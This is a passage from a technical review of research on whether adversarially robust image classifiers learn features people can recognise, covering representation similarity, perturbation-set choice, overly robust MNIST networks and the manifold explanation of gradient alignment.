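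On ordinary images, two networks trained at the same level of robustness chose the same class less often as that level increased. Lower accuracy may be part of the reason, since networks that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. The ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy was 75.8% with standard training and 62.8% with training against changes of Euclidean length 3. But Klabunde and colleagues calculated that, given the networks' accuracies, they could have agreed considerably more than they did. Agreement did increase with robustness when measured relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible agreement, but the researchers consider the lower limit unrealistic.

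They traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns the representation into class scores. When they replaced that layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the same representations, most pairs agreed more than before, and more than standard networks did, even though the new layers were less accurate. The representations therefore had more in common than the original predictions suggested. Still, studying one robust network may be of limited help in predicting what another will answer.

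The CIFAR-10 results call for some caution because those networks vary widely in quality. When trained against changes of length 1, the ResNet-18 was 86.1% accurate and the ResNeXt-50 only 57.5%. A weak relationship between robustness and similarity could partly reflect uneven training.

### Why similarity is not meaning

Two networks can learn exactly the same features without those features being understandable to anyone. If a robust pattern predicts the label, robust training will push every architecture towards it, even if people have no name for the pattern.

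The measures also cannot detect whether individual neurons are interpretable. Klabunde and colleagues note that all four treat two representations as equivalent if they differ only by a rotation, reflection, shift or change of scale. If each neuron in a network had one clear meaning, and the network's representation were rotated so that every neuron mixed many meanings, CKA between the original and rotated versions would still be exactly 1. High similarity among robust networks is therefore not evidence that their individual neurons are easier to interpret, and it cannot test the superposition explanation.

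Convergence makes it less likely that the recognisable features are an accident of ResNet-50. The inverted images are more direct evidence, because people can look at them. Klabunde and colleagues show examples from a VGG-16 and a DenseNet-161, two convolutional designs whose layers are connected quite differently. As in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, only the robust versions added visible parts of the target to the starting photograph, such as a fish's fins and the texture of its body. They left out the dark background. These are only illustrative examples, though.

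### Vision transformers and CLIP

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and learn which patches should exchange information, so a result found in several convolutional networks may not hold for transformers.

*Uncovering Universal Features* reports that adversarial examples made with a slightly robust network fooled other networks into choosing an intended class more often than examples made with a standard network did. This held even between convolutional networks and transformers. The examples also transferred more of the representation. This is evidence that slightly robust networks use features that transformers share, but people might not recognise those features.

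Architecture and pretraining can also change what a model relies on without any robust training. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 pretrained classifiers on images with the texture smoothed away and on images with the shapes scrambled. Convolutional networks tended to rely on texture, while transformers were closer to balanced. People rely strongly on shape, so a transformer may look more human-like than a ResNet even without robust training. Convolutional networks also differed widely from one another. On a scale where values above 0.5 indicate more reliance on shape, relative to the average of the models tested, a ResNet-101 scored 0.363 and the newer ConvNeXt-L 0.563. A fair test of robustness therefore has to compare a robust transformer with a standard transformer that has the same design and training data.

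Heinert and colleagues also found that models with a stronger shape bias were not necessarily more robust to image corruptions such as noise or blur. They cite earlier work in which adversarial training made convolutional networks rely more on shape. So shape bias is not a reliable sign of robustness in general, even though adversarial training may increase it.

The most relevant evidence from larger models concerns CLIP, which learns from captioned images to give matching images and texts similar representations. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) further trained CLIP's image encoder against adversarial examples. They then used the distance between two images' representations to predict how similar people would find the images. Without training on human judgements, the robust encoders matched people's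 judgements of similarity better than existing measures did. The researchers also generated recognisable images from the robust encoders' representations.

This is a stronger kind of evidence than similarity between networks, because people supply the standard of comparison. It also shows that the effect can persist when models are trained on captions instead of a fixed list of classes. But a model can measure visual similarity well without having features that people can name. Someone could agree with a model's high similarity score for two photographs and have no idea which features produced it.

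### Small images and large ones

Most of the striking pictures come from ImageNet, perhaps partly because of its higher resolution. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, which leaves little room for recognisable detail. In *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) compared standard and robust ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on 150 ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels, partly because the larger images allow a closer look. He reports more meaningful representations in the robust networks, but this is a small, single-author study of one architecture family.

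Robustness levels are also hard to compare across datasets because the images differ in size. If the change is spread evenly, a Euclidean length of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel value by about 0.009, while a length of 3 on a 224-by-224 ImageNet image changes each by about 0.008. Using the same length for both datasets would therefore compare very different amounts of robustness.

Datasets also differ in the number and kind of their classes, and Santurkar and colleagues' failure with horses and zebras suggests that this matters. ImageNet has many similar-looking animals, so a classifier needs finer features, which gives robust training more features to select from. This could explain why robust networks converge more consistently on ImageNet than on ImageNet100, which has the same kind of photographs but fewer classes. However, Klabunde and colleagues tested only four architectures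 on ImageNet100.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review of adversarial robustness by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, still treated the claim that robust networks are easier for people to understand as unconfirmed. Researchers have since extended the pictures and the similarity results to more settings, but many combinations of training method, architecture and dataset remain untested.

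| Method | Architecture | Dataset | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Feature pictures, judged by eye | Recognisable (Engstrom and colleagues) |
| Adversarial training | VGG-16, DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | Example inversions, judged by eye | Parts of the target visible (Klabunde and colleagues) |
| Adversarial training | Up to seven convolutional designs | ImageNet, ImageNet100, CIFAR-10 | Similarity on inverted images | Rises on all three (Klabunde and colleagues) |
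| Adversarial training | Up to seven convolutional designs | ImageNet, ImageNet100, CIFAR-10 | Similarity on ordinary images | Rises consistently only on ImageNet (Klabunde and colleagues) |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | CLIP image encoders | Images of varied content | Match with human similarity judgements | Improves (Croce and colleagues) |
| Randomised smoothing | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Generated images, judged by eye | Resemble the target class (Kaur and colleagues) |
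| Input-gradient penalty | Small convolutional networks | Digits and letters | Gradients by eye; human ratings of mistakes | More readable; more reasonable (Ross and Doshi-Velez) |
| 1-Lipschitz network with transport loss | Convolutional networks | Includes ImageNet | Match with human explanations | Close match (Serrurier and colleagues) |
| Randomised smoothing | Vision transformer | ImageNet | Any | **Untested in these studies** |
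| Input-gradient penalty | Any | ImageNet | Any | **Untested in these studies** |
| Adversarial training | Vision transformer trained only on labelled images | ImageNet | Recognisability to people, against a matched standard model | **Untested in these studies** |

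## Does the choice of perturbation supply the human meaning?

Nearly all the training methods compared so far make a network robust to small changes in pixel values, though they differ in how they do it. Researchers chose these changes because the image still looks the same to a person, so the right answer stays the same too. According to the perturbation-choice explanation, the human meaning comes from this choice, because a network that must ignore changes people ignore will rely more on the features people use.

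Some of the researchers who reported recognisable gradients also proposed this explanation. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (the final title of their "No Free Lunch" paper), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) write that the perturbation set "encodes some prior for human perception". They suggest that adversarial training with the right set might be enough to make gradients match human perception better. Engstrom and colleagues compare the idea to convolutional layers, which researchers introduced to build insensitivity to image shifts into the network.

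However, two observers can ignore the same changes and still respond to different things in what remains. Data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies such as crops and mirror images, also teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore. Engstrom and colleagues used it for both their standard and robust networks, and the standard networks' features still looked meaningless. Ignoring some of the changes that people ignore is therefore not enough to make features look meaningful, so if the explanation is right, it must matter which changes the network ignores.

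### A feature that survives because it is large

Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, described earlier, has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones that are useful only when averaged. In the final version, the strong feature is right 95% of the time instead of 70%. The weak features' average has a mean of 0.03 towards the label and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. If an adversary shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, the average has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature never changes sign under this shift, so it is still right 95% of the time.

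Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can be highly accurate on both unchanged and attacked inputs here. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction *d* of unchanged inputs, this adversary can reduce its accuracy to at most 19*d*, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on unchanged inputs can have at most 19% under attack. The factor of 19 is 0.95/0.05, the rate at which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree after the attack divided by the rate before it. On unchanged inputs, they indicate different labels about 5% of the time, and the weak features are nearly always correct. After the attack, they disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong feature is then correct. A classifier that follows the weak features in the rare natural disagreements will therefore be wrong in nearly all the disagreements the attack creates.

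Nothing in this model makes the strong feature meaningful to people. It is robust because its values are one unit from zero and the adversary can move them by only 0.06. It could be a blotch in the corner of every photograph, while the weak features could be the hairs of a cat's coat. A different perturbation set could also reverse the result. If the adversary could change the strong feature freely but not the others, the weak features would be the robust ones, and a classifier could average them and keep its 99.9% accuracy.

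So the model supports only half of the direct-cause explanation. It shows why robust training removes some predictive features, but any link between the remaining features and human recognition has to come from outside the mathematics. The choice of perturbation set is one possible source.

### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues make the role of this choice explicit in a second artificial task. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, with opposite means and the same covariance matrix **Σ**:

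$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\boldsymbol\mu,\;\boldsymbol\Sigma),\qquad \text{prediction}=\operatorname{sign}\!\big(x^{\top}\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\mu\big).$$

The inverse covariance divides the evidence in each direction by the variance there, so a direction in which the data hardly vary counts for a lot, even if the class means are close together along it. The adversary's limit applies to the Euclidean length of a change δ, but the classifier in effect uses the Mahalanobis distance, √(δ<sup>⊤</sup>**Σ**<sup>−1</sup>δ), which measures the change relative to the spread of the data. Non-robust features are directions in which a change has a small Euclidean length but a large Mahalanobis distance.

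Ilyas and colleagues calculate the cost of the mismatch for an adversary who pays a penalty of strength *C* for larger changes. A direction with variance *s* adds

$$\left(\frac{Cs}{Cs-1}\right)^{2}-1$$

to the loss. With *C* = 2, for example, a direction of variance 1 adds 3 and a direction of variance 0.6 adds 35. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when every direction has the same variance, because the two distances then agree up to scale.

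Robust training leaves the estimated means alone but replaces the covariance with

$$\boldsymbol\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\boldsymbol\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\boldsymbol\Sigma+\tfrac14\boldsymbol\Sigma^{2}},$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is very large when the permitted change is tiny. As the permitted change grows, λ falls and the learned covariance looks more like a multiple of *I*, which is the geometry of Euclidean distance.

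A two-dimensional example shows the effect on the gradient. Let the class mean be (1, 0.2), with variance 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The standard classifier's gradient is proportional to (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20), which is 76° away from the line joining the two class means. With λ = 1, the robust variances are about 2.62 and 1.11, the gradient is about (0.38, 0.18), and the angle shrinks to 14°. Ilyas and colleagues prove a similar improvement for the worst-case direction of the means, and suggest it as one reason robust gradients look more meaningful.

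But the gradient turned towards the line between the means because the adversary's limit was Euclidean. If the limit weighted directions differently, the learned covariance would blend with that geometry instead, as a change of coordinates shows. An adversary with great freedom in the first direction and almost none in the second would push the classifier to rely more on the second. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly describe robustness as relative to a "human-selected notion of similarity", and add that interpretable models will require people to build human priors into training. In their analysis, though, people contribute only the choice of Euclidean distance, which is a rather crude account of how people see.

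### Networks that ignore what people see

Euclidean distance agrees with human vision reasonably well for very small changes and badly for larger ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch altered so that a pineapple replaces the bird, a change with a Euclidean length of 19. Random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch easily recognisable. A network trained to withstand all changes of that length would have to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

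Tramèr and colleagues looked for such cases among MNIST's handwritten digits, because it was the only dataset on which researchers could train networks to withstand large changes. They took 100 test digits, found the nearest training digit of another class for each, allowing for slight rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a fixed limit. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

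When each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ limit), at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 21 of the 100 automatically altered digits. Raising the limit to 0.4 increased this to 37 digits. When the only limit was on how many pixels could change, it was 55 digits, and the successful changes altered about 26 pixels on average. Hand-made changes were far more effective at the 0.4 limit, and 88% of them changed the label people gave.

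A network that still gives the original answer on these images is wrong, because they now show a different digit. The table shows the share of relabelled images on which each network agreed with people.

| Network | Few pixels changed | ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 | ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 limit of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

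These percentages rest on few images, and several cells cover changes that the network wasn't trained to resist. But all five robust models that Tramèr and colleagues tested agreed with people less often than the standard network did, on all three sets. When they trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the limit rose, and even limits below 0.1 reduced it somewhat.

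They also tested a model mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the false assumption that no change within the limit alters which digit a person sees.

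Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can be so robust and still do well on ordinary test images because data sets contain overly robust features, which predict the label and withstand large changes but do not define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good predictor of an 8 and withstands ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

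In their artificial version, the meaningful feature is a coordinate that always has the sign of the true class but a size of only 0.5. An accidental feature has a size of 1 and agrees with the class 50.5% of the time in the world at large, but removing odd cases from the training images can raise that agreement to, say, 99%. An adversary who can move each coordinate by 0.99 can reverse the meaningful one but not the accidental one. Robust training therefore discards the meaningful feature and keeps the accidental one. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that robustness favours meaningful features whatever the perturbation set.

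To remedy this, they expanded the set of perturbations, letting the adversary rotate and shift each digit slightly as well as alter its pixels. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the standard network.

Results on digits may not apply to the photographs used in most of the striking pictures. The robust ImageNet networks described earlier withstood changes of length 3 or less, far below the goldfinch's 19, so their perturbation sets contain few changes that would alter what a person sees, except where the object is very small. Tramèr and colleagues also studied only the networks' final answers. They note that Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite inside the network, where robust training makes it harder to give the same representation to two images that look different to people.

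The digit results cast doubt on gradients as evidence. Tsipras and colleagues trained their ℓ∞-robust MNIST network with the same limit of 0.3, and its gradients followed the strokes of the digits. A network can apparently have recognisable gradients while ignoring changes that turn one digit into another. However, gradients also lose their alignment when robust training goes too far, as the next section explains.

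### A perturbation set based on perception

A distance that always matched human judgement would avoid these failures. Researchers can approximate one, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an exact one is as hard as solving the classification task, because it would allow any image to be classified correctly by giving it the label of its nearest neighbour.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by a neural network's activations. If φ(*x*) collects the activations from several layers, rescaled so that no layer dominates by its size, the perturbation set contains every altered image *x*′ with

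$$\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon .$$

To check this distance against human perception, they showed people pairs of photographs, one original and one altered, for a second each, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack. Across the attacks, the average distance computed with AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained in the standard way, correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs people called different. Even an untrained network with random weights matched people's answers better than Euclidean distance did. So a standard network can be used to measure well which changes people notice, although its gradients look like noise.

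Laidlaw and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training each against one perturbation set. They limited the test attacks so that people found the changes about equally hard to see. Spatial attacks bend the image slightly, and recolouring attacks shift its colours. The last column also includes an attack on the image's JPEG compression.

| Trained against | Unchanged images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Spatial attack | Recolouring attack | All five attacks |
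|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Spatial | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| LPIPS distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The network trained with the perceptual distance withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images, without having trained on any of those attacks. But Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack within the perceptual set cut its accuracy to 2.4%.

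If human meaning comes from matching the perturbation set to perception, this network should have more recognisable gradients and features than one trained with ℓ2 perturbations. Laidlaw and colleagues' main experiments measured accuracy and how visible the perturbations were, so they did not test this prediction.

### Would another distance do as well?

Those who see a more general link between robustness and interpretability can reply that the exact distance measure hardly seems to matter. Tsipras and colleagues obtained similar pictures from ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. Smoothing, gradient penalties and limits on a network's sensitivity also produced recognisable gradients or images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the effect seems to be a general property of robust models, but warned that they knew of no formal test with human subjects.

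Training against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks can produce very different robustness. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, the ℓ∞-trained network resisted only 3.7% of ℓ2 attacks. If the two kinds of training still produce similar pictures, the exact distance measure is probably not what makes the features recognisable.

Most of the other evidence varies the training method, not the distance. Smoothing with normally distributed noise guarantees robustness in Euclidean distance, and the gradient penalty and sensitivity limit described earlier also use Euclidean length. The sets of perturbations that Tsipras and colleagues compared are also fairly close in size. Their ℓ∞ limit of 0.005 for ImageNet photographs allows a Euclidean length of up to about 1.9 on a 224-by-224 image, against a limit of 1 for their ℓ2 network. Both sets consist of faint additions to pixel values, nearly all of which people ignore,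 so the perturbation-choice explanation predicts similar pictures.

The spatial and recolouring networks would tell us more, because they were trained against different kinds of perturbation. People hardly notice either change, so a simple version of the perturbation-choice explanation predicts recognisable gradients for both networks. That seems doubtful for recolouring, because the network trained against it was slightly more accurate than the standard one on unchanged images and just as vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks. This suggests that it still relied on the same faint patterns. If its gradients looked like noise, the explanation would need a further condition, that the perturbation set must cover the faint patterns a standard network uses.

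The opposite case would be a set of perturbations that people do not ignore, or one that leaves a meaningless pattern intact, as in the planted-cue test described in a later section. If robust training on such a set still produced features that people recognise, the meaning of those features could not come from the choice of perturbation.

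## Why would robustness make gradients resemble the data?

Real photographs differ from one another in only a small fraction of the ways that pixels can vary. According to the manifold explanation, a standard network's output also depends on pixel changes that never occur in real images, which makes its gradients look like noise. Robust training removes much of this dependence, so the remaining gradient follows the ways real images vary. On this view, what people recognize in the gradients comes mainly from the data, and the exact set of perturbations used in training matters less.

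### Distance to the decision boundary

An early version of the idea compared the gradient with the image itself. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured robustness at an image *x* as the distance to the decision boundary, meaning the length of the shortest change that alters the classifier's answer. Suppose a linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of **w**<sup>⊤</sup>*x*. Its gradient is **w** everywhere, and the distance is

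$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\mathbf w^{\top}x|}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\varphi|,$$

where φ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For an image of length 10, the distance is 5 at an angle of 60° and 10 when the gradient points exactly along the image. So the more robust this classifier is at an image, the more closely its gradient matches that image or its negative.

Etmann and colleagues call the same quantity, |*x*<sup>⊤</sup>∇*f*|/‖∇*f*‖, the alignment of any network's gradient with its input. In deep networks, alignment no longer equals robustness, partly because constant terms inside the network also contribute to its scores. To test how closely the two are still related, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings, varying the strength of the gradient penalty described earlier. For each network, they then searched for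 the nearest adversarial example to each of 1,000 images.

As median robustness increased, median alignment rose steadily on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. But within a single ImageNet network, the images hardest to attack did not have better-aligned gradients. The product *x*<sup>⊤</sup>∇*f* was negative about as often as positive there, so the higher median came from a wider spread in both directions.

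Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. The black background of a digit adds nothing to the product of image and gradient, even where the gradient correctly marks a missing stroke. A gradient identical to the image would get a perfect alignment score without showing which parts of the image mattered.

### Directions in which the data vary

The manifold explanation compares the gradient with the ways an image could realistically change. At each image on the data manifold, the small changes that lead to other realistic images form the tangent space. If P is the projection onto this space, any change *u* has an on-manifold part, P*u*, and an off-manifold part, (*I* − P)*u*, which is perpendicular to the space. Slightly lengthening a dog's ear is an on-manifold change, while adding faint speckle across the picture is almost entirely off-manifold.

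*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) measured what fraction of a gradient's length lies in the tangent space. For a *k*-dimensional manifold of images with *d* pixel values, a random direction scores about √(*k*/*d*), which is about 0.1 on a set of artificial digits with *k* = 10 and *d* = 1,024. Standard networks' gradients scored above the random baseline on all six data sets, and ℓ2 adversarial training raised the scores further. In ordinary training, alignment got worse as the network fitted the labels more closely, and good accuracy on new images did not guarantee aligned gradients.

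Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju turned this observation into a theory. For a class score *f* and random noise *u*, Srinivas and colleagues define a model as ρ₁-off-manifold robust if

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,[f(x+(I-\mathrm P)u)-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb E\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2}\le\rho_1,$$

and its gradient as ρ₂-aligned with the manifold if

$$\frac{\lVert (I-\mathrm P)\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\le\rho_2 .$$

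They prove that the two ratios are equal when the noise is normally distributed and its size σ shrinks towards zero. Tiny noise *u* changes the output by about ∇*f*<sup>⊤</sup>*u*. The average squared change is σ²‖∇*f*‖² for the full noise and σ²‖(*I* − P)∇*f*‖² for its off-manifold part, so σ² cancels and the first ratio becomes the second. Larger noise requires assumptions about the manifold's shape, because a large off-manifold step from one image could land on a different part of a curved manifold.

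For small changes, then, a model ignores off-manifold noise exactly when it has an on-manifold gradient. The theorem does not show why training would produce such a model.

### What an ideal classifier responds to

Part of the reason may be that the best possible classifier has it. If someone knew exactly how likely each image was within each class, they could calculate the true probability of every label. The gradient of this ideal classifier is

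$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

Each term on the right points along the data manifold, so their combination does too. Strictly speaking, the ideal classifier is undefined off the manifold, because real images have zero probability there. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a slightly blurred version of the data distribution.

They then divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. If people photograph cats and dogs against the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The distractor contributes the same vector **d** to every class's term. Since the class probabilities add up to one, its total contribution is **d** − Σⱼ *p*(*j* | *x*)**d** = 0. The ideal classifier's gradient therefore lies on what Srinivas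 and colleagues call the signal manifold and highlights only the parts of the image that help identify the class.

"Signal" here is a statistical term, so it includes any background that helps to predict the label, and the ideal classifier's gradient will highlight that background. Some data sets have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues give as examples MNIST and data sets of many diverse classes in which the background helps to predict the label.

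### Why an equal penalty has unequal effects

Adversarial training, random noise and gradient penalties treat all directions in pixel space alike, so it is not obvious why they would favour the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues' main argument starts from the gradient penalty. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the penalty splits in two:

$$L+\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = L+\lambda\lVert\mathrm P\nabla f\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert(I-\mathrm P)\nabla f\rVert^2 .$$

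All the training images lie on the manifold. The network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell them apart, so reducing it eventually makes the fit worse. The network can lose its off-manifold sensitivity and still fit the training images equally well.

Suppose a linear model has weights (1, 0.9) and is trained on data in which the second coordinate is always zero and the correct output equals the first. The off-manifold share of its sensitivity is 0.9²/(1² + 0.9²) = 0.81/1.81, or about 45%, and its gradient points 42° away from the line on which the data lie. Ordinary training doesn't correct this because the 0.9 weight is always multiplied by zero and so never causes an error.

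With a penalty λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) added to the mean squared error, the best weights are 1/(1 + λ) and 0 if the first coordinate has variance 1. With λ = 0.1, the first weight is about 0.91. The penalty removes the off-manifold weight, which does not worsen the fit, and shrinks the useful weight only a little. Srinivas and colleagues note that the same holds for linear models in general, because penalised weights are a combination of the training examples, but they have no proof for deep networks.

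Real images also lack such a sharp division between directions that vary and directions that do not. If the second coordinate had a small variance *s* and helped to predict the output, the penalty would leave *s*/(*s* + λ) of its weight. With λ = 0.1, a direction of variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, and a direction of variance 0.01 keeps 9%. A robustness penalty therefore suppresses directions that vary slightly as well as those that never vary.

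The faint patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' wrong-label experiment helped to classify real photographs, so they cannot lie entirely off the manifold. Robust training must therefore remove some useful sensitivity as well as the useless kind. The direct-cause explanation describes the removal of useful sensitivity.

The manifold explanation and the simple perturbation-choice explanation make opposite predictions about the network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against bent images. A slightly bent photograph is still plausible, so the change is largely on-manifold. If the manifold explanation is right, training against such changes would leave most off-manifold sensitivity in place, and the gradients should still look noisy.

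### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested their account mainly with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the strength of several robust objectives, including the gradient penalty, training on noisy images and ℓ2 adversarial training, and used ten random seeds for the main results. They estimated the tangent space at each photograph with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Theirs reduced the 3,072 pixel values to 128 numbers. They then moved photographs by the same distance along the estimated manifold or away from it, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

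Nobody has the ideal classifier, so they judged the gradients against the score, ∇ log *p*(*x* | *y*), which is the direction in which an image becomes more likely. They estimated the score with a diffusion model. If *D*(*x*, σ) is the model's denoised version of an image with noise level σ, the estimated score is (*D*(*x*, σ) − *x*)/σ². They compared each gradient with this score using LPIPS, the distance based on a neural network's activations that Laidlaw and colleagues also used.

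All the objectives produced the same sequence as their strength increased.

| Regime | Effect of off-manifold changes | Effect of on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Large | Large | High | Look like noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Small | Still large | High | Most similar to the diffusion model's score |
| Excessive robustness | Small | Small | Drops sharply | Lose their similarity to the score |

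With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. With even stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity and accuracy fell too.

The ImageNet results are limited but consistent with this. Among adversarially trained networks, the gradients' similarity to the score rose with robustness. But when Srinivas and colleagues trained excessively robust networks on a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, both accuracy and similarity declined.

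The two-coordinate example does not explain that decline in similarity, because a stronger penalty shrinks the remaining weight without changing the gradient's direction. An example with several useful directions might explain it. With λ = 10, a direction of variance 1 keeps 9% of its weight and a direction of variance 0.01 keeps 0.1%, so the gradient lies almost entirely along the directions in which the data vary most. In photographs, those directions might capture overall brightness but little of the detail that makes an object recognisable.

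Srinivas and colleagues recommend that a model be no more robust than the ideal classifier. Accuracy may not always fall when a network passes that point. The digit networks of Tramèr and colleagues stayed accurate on ordinary test images, yet gave the same answer after an image was changed from one digit into another.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the role of the signal by placing the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit at random, then adding noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network already withstood noise on the letter better than noise on the digit. The difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network, and its gradients were recognisable. This supports the idea that robust training makes a network ignore distractors, but a letter that is the same in every image and sits in its own half of the picture is much easier to ignore than a natural background.

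### From the manifold to the human eye

The CIFAR-10 results depend on how well the autoencoder approximates the manifold. A code of 128 numbers cannot capture every detail of a photograph, so some real texture may count as off-manifold.

The Bayes-aligned regime is also easier to reach than it sounds, because it compares changes of equal length. A network can be less sensitive off the manifold than on it while most of its gradient still points off the manifold. The estimated manifold has 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 of the input's 3,072 dimensions off the manifold. If random changes of the same length have the same average squared effect on and off the manifold, 2,944/3,072 of the gradient's squared length, or 96%, is off-manifold. For the two shares to be equal, off-manifold changes would need to have about 1/23 of the average squared effect of on-manifold ones.

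The score is an imperfect standard too. The ideal classifier's gradient subtracts whatever the classes have in common, while the score for a class includes it. A gradient that depicts the whole photograph, including the background, could therefore match the score better than one that highlights only the animal. The match is also measured with a neural network, LPIPS, whose similarity ratings agree well with people's for photographs but may not for gradients, which are a different kind of picture.

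Even a perfect measurement would not explain why people recognise on-manifold gradients. Srinivas and colleagues state the link between being on-manifold and being recognisable as a hypothesis. The best evidence for it comes from Bordt and colleagues, who asked people to compare pictures without telling them what the pictures were. Participants judged the on-manifold parts of attributions for handwritten digits to be more structured than the off-manifold parts. For CIFAR-10, participants judged that multiplying the gradient by the image, which gave attributions better aligned with the manifold, highlighted the object better than the plain gradient did. This second comparison is weak evidence, because multiplying by the image puts part of the photograph into the attribution.

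Bordt and colleagues also point out that the on-manifold part of an attribution always looks structured, whether or not it explains the network's decision. Even random attributions look structured when projected onto the data manifold's tangent space. People may therefore be recognising the data in a gradient while learning little about the network, which is a version of the measurement explanation.

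Gradients at real photographs are also a poor guide to how a network behaves on other inputs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli started from random noise and followed a classifier's gradient until it was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, more robust ones tended to accept a lower-dimensional set of images, but even the most robust accepted a set with far more dimensions than people do.

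This limits how human-like robust networks can be, but it does not refute the manifold explanation, because a model can ignore off-manifold changes without rejecting off-manifold inputs. In the two-coordinate example, the penalised model ignores the second coordinate, so it gives the same confident answer whatever value that coordinate takes. The inputs it accepts therefore fill a region of the plane, even though the data lie on a line.

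### A classifier as a model of its data

The comparison with a diffusion model has a basis in earlier work by Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. An energy-based model assigns each input a number, its energy, which is low for likely inputs and high for unlikely ones. Grathwohl and colleagues showed how to read these energies from an ordinary classifier. If *f*<sub>y</sub>(*x*) is the raw score for class *y*, then

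$$E(x,y)=-f_y(x),\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)},\qquad p(x)\propto e^{-E(x)},$$

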